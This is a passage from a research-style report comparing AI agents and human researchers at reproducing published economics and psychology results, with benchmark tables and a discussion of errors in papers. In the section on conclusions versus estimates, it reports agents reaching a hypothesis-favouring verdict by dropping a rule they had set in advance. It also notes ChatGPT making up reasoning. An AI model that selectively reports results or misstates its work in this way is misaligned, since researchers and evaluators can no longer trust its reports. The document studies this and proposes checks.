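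The 24 percent calls for caution mainly because the agent did not always recompute results from the original data. Where those data were unavailable, it received data from a later replication of the study. The replication data came from different people, so the agent could analyze the data correctly and still get a different effect. Holtdirk and colleagues found that agreement was higher with the original data.

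Human reanalyses also exist for 82 of the 169 scored studies, and most of these 82 had their original data. Claude Opus 4.7 came within 0.05 in 40 percent of them and matched 95 percent of the conclusions. On the other 87 studies, it came within 0.05 in only about 9 percent and matched about two thirds of the conclusions, as calculated from the published percentages. The 40 percent figure is therefore a better guide to how well it recomputes a result, though the two groups may differ in ways besides data availability.

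The models also tended to succeed on the same studies. The effects from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were either both within 0.05 or both outside it in 85 percent of cases, compared with about 58 percent expected if their successes were unrelated. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the studies, their data or the conversion to *d*, and less from the particular model.

The conversion to *d* can fail badly. Of 6,300 runs across all models and prompts, 20 gave a *d* above 10 in absolute value. In nine of these runs, the agent ran a rank-based test on five observations and reported its statistic of 15 as if it were a *z*, which produced a *d* of about 40,000. Holtdirk and colleagues reviewed and excluded all 20 runs.

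### Without the methods section

Holtdirk and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.7 a version of each paper without the methods section and another with only the title and abstract.

| The agent received | Effect within 0.05 | Effect within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 24% | 50% |
| Paper without methods | 24% | 52% |
| Abstract only | 22% | 46% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the model relies mainly on the claim and the structure of the dataset. Once it has found a plausible way to test the claim, a fuller description of the methods does little to change its choice. In the training study, an agent given only the claim "completing the programme raised earnings" and a dataset with one earnings column and one completion column would probably run a regression close to the published one.

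Methods sections can still help with replication. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to recover specific coefficients, adding the regression specification clearly raised agreement on sign and stars. A description of the methods seems to matter more when the agent must reproduce one particular regression than when any reasonable test of the claim will do. Even perfect instructions can't recover the original number if the agent has data on different people, and in large samples the limits are wide enough for several different regressions to pass.

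The agent's score fell only slightly when it was given just the abstract, which is evidence that it was not copying its statistics from the results section. Memory does not seem to explain the scores either. When asked about the papers without the data, Claude Opus 4.7 said it knew 14 of the 180, but none of the effects it recalled was within 0.20 of the published one. Holtdirk and colleagues note that having seen a paper in training could still help a model choose the right analysis.

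### When the conclusion changes but the estimates do not

An agent calculates its results and words its conclusion in separate steps, and a prompt can influence one without the other. Holtdirk and colleagues tested this with mild instructions telling Claude Opus 4.7 to act either as a supportive analyst who expected the claim to hold up or as a sceptical one. It matched 82 percent of conclusions with the supportive prompt, 77 percent with the sceptical prompt and 80 percent with the neutral prompt.

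Alizadeh and colleagues used prompts that pushed the same model much harder. Their agents tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed, and could choose their own methods. Each agent did 20 runs under each prompt. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in two runs and Codex, running on GPT-5.5, in three. A similar share of the human teams had supported it, eight of the 72 with a recorded verdict.

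The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code now supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, although its estimates changed little. On average, 26.0 percent of the estimates in a run were negative and statistically significant, up from 18.7 percent. Codex supported the hypothesis in five runs.

Claude Code averaged 53 estimates per run under the neutral prompt, so it had many results to choose from. Some of its plans set a rule in advance, such as requiring at least four of six coefficients to be negative and significant. Ten of its 20 written conclusions cited such a rule under the neutral prompt, but only two did under the stronger prompt. It reached the desired verdict mostly by leaving out the rule, and seldom by loosening it. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the rule before the run and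 applying it to the agent's numbers, instead of accepting the agent's verdict.

Human researchers' conclusions do not strictly follow their estimates either. Alizadeh and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the 73 teams, in which the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

### The same studies reanalysed by people

Holtdirk and colleagues took their human reanalyses from Multi100, in which 507 analysts reanalysed 100 published studies over several years. Each human effect size is the average across everyone who reanalysed that study. These are the results for the 82 studies with usable estimates from both Claude Opus 4.7 and people.

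| Agreement with the original paper | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human reanalysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |
| Effect within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was closer to the paper than the human researchers were on two measures and about level with them on the third. The difference of 12 percentage points on the strict limit could be chance. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about 2 points in favour of the humans to 27 in favour of the model. The difference in conclusions is harder to attribute to chance, but an agent that always agreed with the paper would have scored higher than both the model and the humans.

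Holtdirk and colleagues warn against using the table to judge whether the agent or the human analysts did better, because the two had different tasks. The human analysts could pursue any specification they thought defensible and were not trying to recover the published number. The agent had the same access to the paper but was instructed to follow its methods section. The agent may therefore have agreed more with the paper because it followed the paper's analysis more closely, not because it was more accurate.

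Suppose the people who enrolled in the training programme were already earning more than those who didn't, and the paper did not control for this. A human analyst adds earlier earnings to the regression and gets a coefficient of 5.0 with a standard error of 5.0. An agent follows the paper and gets 12.0. The agent matches the paper's effect and conclusion, while the human's coefficient falls outside the strict limit and the human calls the result inconclusive. But the human's answer is probably better if the question is how the programme affected earnings.

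The correlations across the 82 studies fit this explanation. The model's effects had a correlation of 0.46 with the published effects and 0.11 with the human reanalysts' effects, and the latter is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same instruction, either to reproduce the paper's number or to run the best test of its claim.

### Research teams with and without ChatGPT

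*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that gave people and AI the same task. The experiment divided 288 researchers into 103 teams at seven events between February and November 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks. The teams had the original data and code, so reproducing a result meant getting the code to run and produce numbers in line with the paper.

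The researchers randomly assigned the teams to three ways of working:

- Human-only teams could not use any AI.
- AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked.
- AI-led teams had to let ChatGPT direct the work. They could not read the paper, code or data themselves, but uploaded the files and followed its instructions. If ChatGPT could not run the analysis, they could run the code it gave them on their own computers.

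| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

ChatGPT did not measurably improve the work of the teams it assisted, and those teams found fewer major errors than human-only teams. Putting ChatGPT in charge lowered the reproduction rate by more than 50 percentage points. In later focus groups, members of AI-led teams said that ChatGPT made up reasoning, could handle only a limited amount of material at once, and required long rounds of debugging.

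These results come from a very old set-up, in which the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window and people passed files and error messages back and forth. An agent in 2026 opens the files and reruns the code itself. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4 percent of tasks right on SocSci-Repro-Bench, which also supplies the original code. The papers and scoring differ, so this does not show that agents match the human teams, but it does make 37 percent a poor estimate of what agents can now do. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues describe their AI-led result as probably a lower bound.

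The human-only rate of 94 percent also reflects a favourable starting point, because the organisers had already reproduced the selected results with only small adjustments, such as changing file paths. Any failure is therefore due to the team or the time limit rather than a broken package.

A success rate of 37 percent could still be useful for papers that nobody would otherwise check. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite a cost of about $365 to reproduce a study, averaged across ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data editing. If its successes were reliable, an automatic first pass could confirm some papers cheaply and leave the rest to people.

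### How often people recover published results

For a broader comparison with human researchers, Brodeur et al. (published in April 2026) had teams of researchers reanalyse 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. With the original data and code, the teams could reproduce more than 85 percent of the published claims. In the other cases, the package was incomplete, the code did not run or its output did not match the paper. An agent that reran these packages could therefore score well below 100 percent without making a mistake. The papers came from journals that require authors to share data and code, so the rate is probably lower at journals without this requirement.

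The teams then changed the analyses in ways they considered reasonable. Of the estimates that were originally significant at the 5 percent level, 72 percent remained significant and in the same direction. The rate depended on what they changed:

| What the reanalysis changed | Still significant, same direction |
|---|---|
| Control variables | 78% |
| Method for standard errors, such as the level of clustering | 74% |
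| Sample | 64% |
| Definition of the outcome | 45% |

Some reanalyses changed several things at once, so the rows don't isolate the effect of each choice. They still suggest that an agent that has to guess the definition of the outcome is much more likely to lose a significant result than one that has to guess a control variable. The 72 percent shouldn't be used as a pass mark for recomputation, because these teams deliberately departed from the published analysis, and an agent trying to follow it should do better.

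Averages can also make agreement on effect size look closer than it is. The median reanalysed effect was 99 percent as large as the original because larger and smaller results roughly balanced, but only 69 percent of effects were between half and twice their original size. Another 16 percent at least doubled, 9 percent fell to half or less, and 6 percent changed direction.

Some teams also rewrote the original analysis in different statistical software, which is close to what an agent does when it translates Stata code into Python. More than half of these 23 attempts produced results that differed from the published ones, with major differences in three and minor differences in ten, although the cause was sometimes the original code. Exact-match scores for agents that have to change software should be interpreted with these human results in mind.

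Human teams with more coding experience found lower rates of robustness, perhaps because they were better at spotting fragile results. An agent's apparent rate of agreement with human checkers could therefore depend on how experienced those checkers were.

### Agents and economists on one question

Economist Serafin Grundl compared people and AI agents on a question with no published number to match. According to RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), 146 human teams and three agents estimated how eligibility for DACA affected full-time employment. DACA is a US programme that gives some immigrants who arrived as children temporary protection from deportation and permission to work. Each team and agent did the task three times, with less freedom each time. They first designed their own study, then followed a prescribed research design, and finally followed that design using a cleaned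 dataset.

AI agents and human economists generally obtained similar median estimates, according to the paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*. Estimates varied widely within both groups, but the human estimates had wider tails, with more answers far from the middle. Since nobody knows the true effect, neither finding shows who was more accurate. An unusual human estimate may come from a mistake or a better idea. In Gao and Xiao's study of trading data, agents never proposed some of the analytical choices that human researchers had suggested.

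Grundl then had three models review the code and reports. Each reviewer compared the same 300 groups of submissions, with one from a human team and one from each agent in every group. All three reviewers produced the same average ranking:

1. Codex with GPT-5.4
2. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex
3. Claude Code with Opus 4.6
4. Human researchers

The reviewers were GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so two of them judged work by their own model. Favouritism towards their own model can't explain the whole ranking, because Opus 4.6 placed both Codex agents above Claude Code, and Gemini had no submission. But all three reviewers may prefer the way language models write code and reports. A better test would have experienced economists rank the same submissions without knowing who wrote them.

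## When the published number is not the right answer

Every measure so far treats the printed number as correct. Let *b* be the printed coefficient, *a* the agent's, and *c* the one that a correct analysis of the data would give. Then

*a* − *b* = (*a* − *c*) + (*c* − *b*)

The difference between the agent's number, *a*, and the published number, *b*, is the sum of the agent's own error, *a* − *c*, and the paper's error, *c* − *b*, where *c* is the correct number. Evaluators observe only the total. If the paper is wrong, an agent with the correct answer loses points for the paper's error, while an agent that repeats the error gets full marks.

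The table gives four ways in which this can happen, using the training study.

| Problem | Example | What a careful agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| The paper omits a choice | It controls for age but doesn't mention that it used age bands | Enter age as a number |
| The paper contradicts its code | The text describes dropping the top 1 percent of earners, but the script drops the top 5 percent | Follow the text |
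| Data are missing | The package lacks the records from one town | Use the other towns, or report the gap |
| The published result is mistaken | The script treats −9, the code for missing earnings, as real earnings | Remove those rows |

### Choices the paper leaves out

Kohler and colleagues tried to find what caused the mismatches in their April 2026 test. For numbers graded B or lower, GPT-5.4 found the relevant code in the original package and in the agent's script, and described how the two differed. A language model then compared the paper, the summary given to the agent and both sets of code, and assigned a cause. The published counts cover tables with an overall grade below B.

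More than three quarters of the divergences had an identifiable source. The most common was an incomplete or incorrect description of the code in the paper, which doesn't mean that the paper's findings were wrong. Agent errors were the second most common source, but they made up a fairly small share of the total for the strongest agents. Missing data and faulty summaries accounted for most of the rest.

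In one *Economic Journal* paper, the data store political party as a number, and the paper doesn't explain which number means Democrat. Claude Code assumed 100, a sensible guess because that is the code for Democrats in Voteview, the standard database of US congressional votes. It got a C for the table. GPT-5.4 on OpenCode correctly assumed 200 and got a B. Another paper reported an F-statistic without naming the version. Claude Code used the version supplied by a Python package and got a D, while GPT-5.4 rebuilt the version that the original Stata command computes and got a B.

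When a paper omits a detail, the agent's result diverges from the published one only if the agent guesses wrong, so the number of divergences blamed on papers varies between agents that worked on the same papers. Who is at fault for a wrong guess is also debatable, because a careful agent might have tested its assumption about party codes against something else in the data, such as the number of seats each party was known to hold.

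A language model assigned the causes, so people checked a sample. They confirmed that 49 of 53 divergences (92 percent) were meaningful, but they confirmed only 33 of 49 assigned causes (67 percent). They were unsure about ten of the other causes and judged six wrong. The share attributed to agents also changed when Claude assigned the causes. The evidence that the code differed is therefore much stronger than the evidence about what caused the differences, and Kohler and colleagues treat the shares as indicative only.

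Undocumented data cleaning is a problem for human researchers too. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Pörtner reports on 146 research teams that estimated the same effect. These appear to be the teams that Grundl compared with AI agents. Agreement fell when the teams had to use a shared research design, partly because some did not follow it correctly. Agreement improved when the organisers also restricted how teams could clean and prepare the data.

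If a detail is missing, an evaluator can supply it or accept the result of every reasonable reading, such as the alternative estimate in the smoking task.

### When the text and the code disagree

Kohler and colleagues put omissions and contradictions in the same category, but a contradiction is a bigger problem for the agent, which can follow the written method exactly and still get the wrong number.

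*Can AI do replications?* (2026), by economist Michael Wiebe, describes several contradictions he found in a 2021 paper by Enrico Moretti on whether inventors patent more in larger clusters. In one analysis, the text describes the outcome as the logarithm of citations, but the code first adds 0.00001 to the citations because zero has no logarithm. Going from no citations to one then raises the outcome by 11.5, while going from one to 100 raises it by only 4.6. The regression therefore depends mostly on whether a patent has any citations. Adding 1 instead would make these increases 0.7 and 3.9.

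Wiebe notes that adding 0.00001 flips the sign of the estimate. An agent that read "log citations" and made the common choice of adding 1 could therefore fail even on sign agreement. The paper's text also describes using an inventor's most frequent cluster size, but the code takes the average.

An agent that reports a conflict between a paper and its code would be useful to an editor, but a score based only on matching the published number gives it no credit. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tests this skill directly with a dataset of 635 discrepancies between papers and code, of which 92 are real and 543 are synthetic. A high score would therefore mostly reflect success on synthetic cases.

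### Discrepancies in 3,460 economics articles

Schwartz and colleagues searched for mismatches on a much larger scale in September 2026. They downloaded every available replication package for articles published since 2000 in five journals: the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. In their workflow, a language model reruns the original calculations and compares the results with the published findings. Across 4,452 packages, the workflow flagged differences in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78 percent).

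The 78 percent figure counts a small mismatch in an appendix the same as an error in the main estimate, so it doesn't show how many articles have a wrong main result. Long articles also have more numbers that could fail to match. The 48 papers in Kohler and colleagues' test had an average of 296 numbers in their tables. If each number in a paper of that length had an independent 0.5 percent chance of not matching, 77 percent of such papers would have at least one mismatch.

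The count also doesn't separate real discrepancies from false alarms. Schwartz and colleagues use reproduction partly to check whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, so a flag can also mean that the workflow made a mistake. The total may change, because they were still improving the workflow as they learned from individual cases, and the calculations were less complete for appendices than for articles. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which did not endorse the results.

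Narrower comparisons find far fewer problems. Brodeur et al. reproduced more than 85 percent of published claims. Xu and Yang, who compared only coefficients in the main regression tables of political science papers, found just one paper among 251 whose code ran but gave different values.

A review of recent economics papers suggests that few flagged issues are serious. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes the review, which was done by *The Economist* and Refine, a company that checks research. Refine used several AI models, with a human check for serious errors, to review 100 randomly chosen papers accepted by the top five journals in the first nine months of 2026. It flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error (95 percent interval about 4 to 16 percent). Many of the other issues concerned interpretation or inconsistencies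 between tables and text.

Flags that look serious can also be false. In November 2026, for example, an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 reported what it called 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. Computer scientist Greg Durrett asked an astrophysicist, Paul Torrey, to look at a few of them. Torrey judged that one flagged claim, that simulations matched observations, was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) concludes that many of the supposed errors were the AI's own. A few cases can't establish a false-alarm rate, but they are a good reason to have an expert check a sample of flags before counting them as errors.

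Schwartz and colleagues also found that removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100 percent in 963 of the 1,908 articles they tested. A coefficient near zero can easily change by that percentage even when the absolute change is small. Still, an agent that loses one record can miss a published coefficient by a wide margin.

In other articles, the original calculation can be improved. The workflow found mathematical reformulations in 1,324 articles, and some of these reformulations replace an approximation with an exact formula. An agent that used the exact formula would get a more accurate answer than the paper's and might fail an exact-match test because of it.

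### Missing or altered data

Missing data can make it impossible to reproduce the published number. Xu and Yang ran their workflow on 92 studies that used instrumental variables, and it succeeded for 87 percent of them. The failures came from incomplete replication packages, not calculation problems. Kohler and colleagues kept some papers with only partial data, so a few of the numbers they asked for may have been impossible to compute.

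Altered data are a greater hazard because the code still runs. When a company won't let researchers publish its records, they sometimes post synthetic or disguised data instead. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) found such data in the packages for 18 research designs, compared with 41 that had usable data. An agent could run the right regression on synthetic data and get a coefficient unrelated to the published one. The best answer would be that the result cannot be checked, but an agent gets credit for saying so only if the benchmark allows it, as SocSci-Repro-Bench does with its "No Data" answer.

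Even when the raw data exist, the steps between them and the final dataset may be lost. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes 67 human teams that checked 64 psychology articles. Of the attempts that started from the authors' final dataset, 58.2 percent were fully successful, compared with 28.4 percent of those that started from the raw data. The teams mostly had difficulty reconstructing exclusions, variables and the final sample, which is the work that Kohler and colleagues gave their agents.

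Databases also change after a paper appears. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, an AI auditor examined 271 papers for which the agents' estimate differed from the published one by more than 10 percent and by more than rounding could explain. It found more than minor errors in the agents' work on only 24 papers, and 14 of those passed after the agents made corrections. Newer versions of the databases could explain many of the other misses. But the auditor may have overlooked mistakes, and for 115 papers, the agents had still not resolved all the fixable differences that another AI reviewer listed between their samples and the papers' sample rules.

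### Mistakes in the published result

Suppose average weekly earnings are $412 for people who completed the training and $400 for everyone else. Earnings are missing, and coded as −9, for 1 percent of the trained group and 3 percent of the others. Ignoring the controls, the correct coefficient is 12.0. If the published script treats −9 as real earnings, the averages become $407.8 and $387.7, and the published coefficient is 20.1.

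An agent that removes the missing values gets 12.0, which differs from the published number by 40 percent and earns a D on Kohler and colleagues' scale. An agent that repeats the paper's mistake gets an A.

The code for Moretti's paper was supposed to calculate changes within each city, but it did not sort the data by city first, so it subtracted one city's value from another's. An agent that built the variable correctly would get a different estimate from the published one. The cleaning code also merges files in a way that produces a different dataset each time it runs, so rerunning the package does not give a stable reference value either.

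Wiebe tested whether AI could find ten problems in this paper. For each problem, he gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the paper and the relevant code, and asked whether the method was sound and whether the code implemented it. Refine's tool, which reviews a whole paper at once, received the paper and code in a single file. None of them ran the code. Wiebe graded the answers himself from 0 to 10.

| Problem | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Refine |
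|---|---|---|---|
| Data not sorted by city | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Merges that change the data on each run | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Group indicators left out of a regression | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Errors in the citation outcome | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Errors in measuring cluster size and inventor quality | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over all ten problems | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

The two GPT models had almost the same average but missed different problems. Taking the better of their two grades for each problem would give an average of 7.2. Wiebe adds that GPT-5.2 had found the missing group indicators in an earlier attempt, so some of the difference is due to chance. He acknowledges that the comparison with Refine is unfair because he could not direct it to a particular result and its developers did not design it to check code.

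These models are now out of date. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured the share of known errors that models detect in their own benchmark of policy evaluation research. About eighteen months before their September 2026 paper, the first reasoning models detected around 30 percent. By February 2026 the best models detected five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol detected 99 percent on the part of the benchmark with single errors.

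A useful checker needs more than high recall, because a program that flagged every line of every paper would have a recall of 100 percent. Every case in Wiebe's test contained a problem, so the test could not show how often the models flag correct results. He suggests also giving them a correct result to see whether they invent a flaw.

### Tests that include bad papers

A test that contains only reproducible papers can't measure whether an agent would catch a bad one, because an agent that always answers "reproducible" would be right every time. CORE-Bench, for example, contains only fully reproducible papers.

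*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, February 2026) tests agents on 39 claims from the SCORE project. Human teams had already tested each claim on new data, and reported that 20 met the criteria for a successful replication and 19 did not. The agent starts with the paper and the claim, extracts the details and searches the web for suitable new data. It then receives data the researchers have prepared, so a failed search does not affect the later steps. It plans and runs the analysis, and decides whether the effect is significant at the 5 percent level in the original direction. An inconclusive answer counts as wrong.

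| Model | Score for running the analysis | Same verdict as the human team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 76.9% |
| o3 | 95.2 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.5 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.1 | 48.7% |

GPT-5-mini did no better than always giving the same verdict, which would be right about half the time. GPT-4o rated GPT-5 and o3 about equally on how well they ran the analyses, but GPT-5 reached the right verdict on four more claims. Code that runs properly can still lead to a wrong conclusion, for instance when the agent changes a detail while translating the original script into Python. With only 39 claims, the 95 percent interval around GPT-5's score is about 64 to 90 percent. All four models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

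If a finding was a fluke of the original sample, it may fail on new data even though its published numbers are correct and an agent could reproduce them exactly. *ReplicatorBench* tests whether agents recognise claims that fail on new data, so it doesn't test whether they can spot a misprint or a coding error. To test that, an evaluator could plant errors in some papers, leave others unchanged, and report the share of planted errors that the agent found and the share of unchanged papers that it wrongly flagged.

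### The case for using the printed number anyway

The printed number is a useful reference because it is public and fixed. Two evaluators who use the same rule will give an answer the same score, and a program can compare thousands of cells with very little computation. Kohler and colleagues chose this approach partly because language models have not been well validated as judges. Asking experts for the right answer would be slow, and they might disagree. Even with the paper and both sets of code, the people who checked the error tracing were unsure about ten of 49 causes.

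Mistakes in papers distort agents' scores more than they distort comparisons between agents. If 10 percent of the reference values are wrong, an agent that is always right scores 90 percent, but the other agents are scored against the same wrong values. The ranking can still change if one agent tends to correct mistakes while another repeats them, or if one happens to guess the authors' undocumented choices.

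Testing agents only on verified papers removes part of the problem. The Institute for Replication had reviewed the packages for the papers that Kohler and colleagues used, run the code step by step and contacted the authors. This should exclude most misprints and packages that cannot produce the published results. Verification does not fill gaps in the text, so undocumented choices were still the largest source of divergences in these 48 papers. It may also miss a coding error that produces exactly the published number. The script that treats −9 as earnings would pass, because it returns 20.1 every time. Scores on verified papers may also be too optimistic, as with SocSci-Repro-Bench.

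An easy improvement is to keep the automatic score and have people review a random sample of the answers. Suppose an agent matches 80 of 100 published numbers, and reviewers find that it was right in 5 of the 20 mismatches. Counting those answers as correct raises its score to 85. The sample should also include matches, because some of the 80 may be published mistakes that the agent repeated, and reviewing only mismatches can never lower a score.
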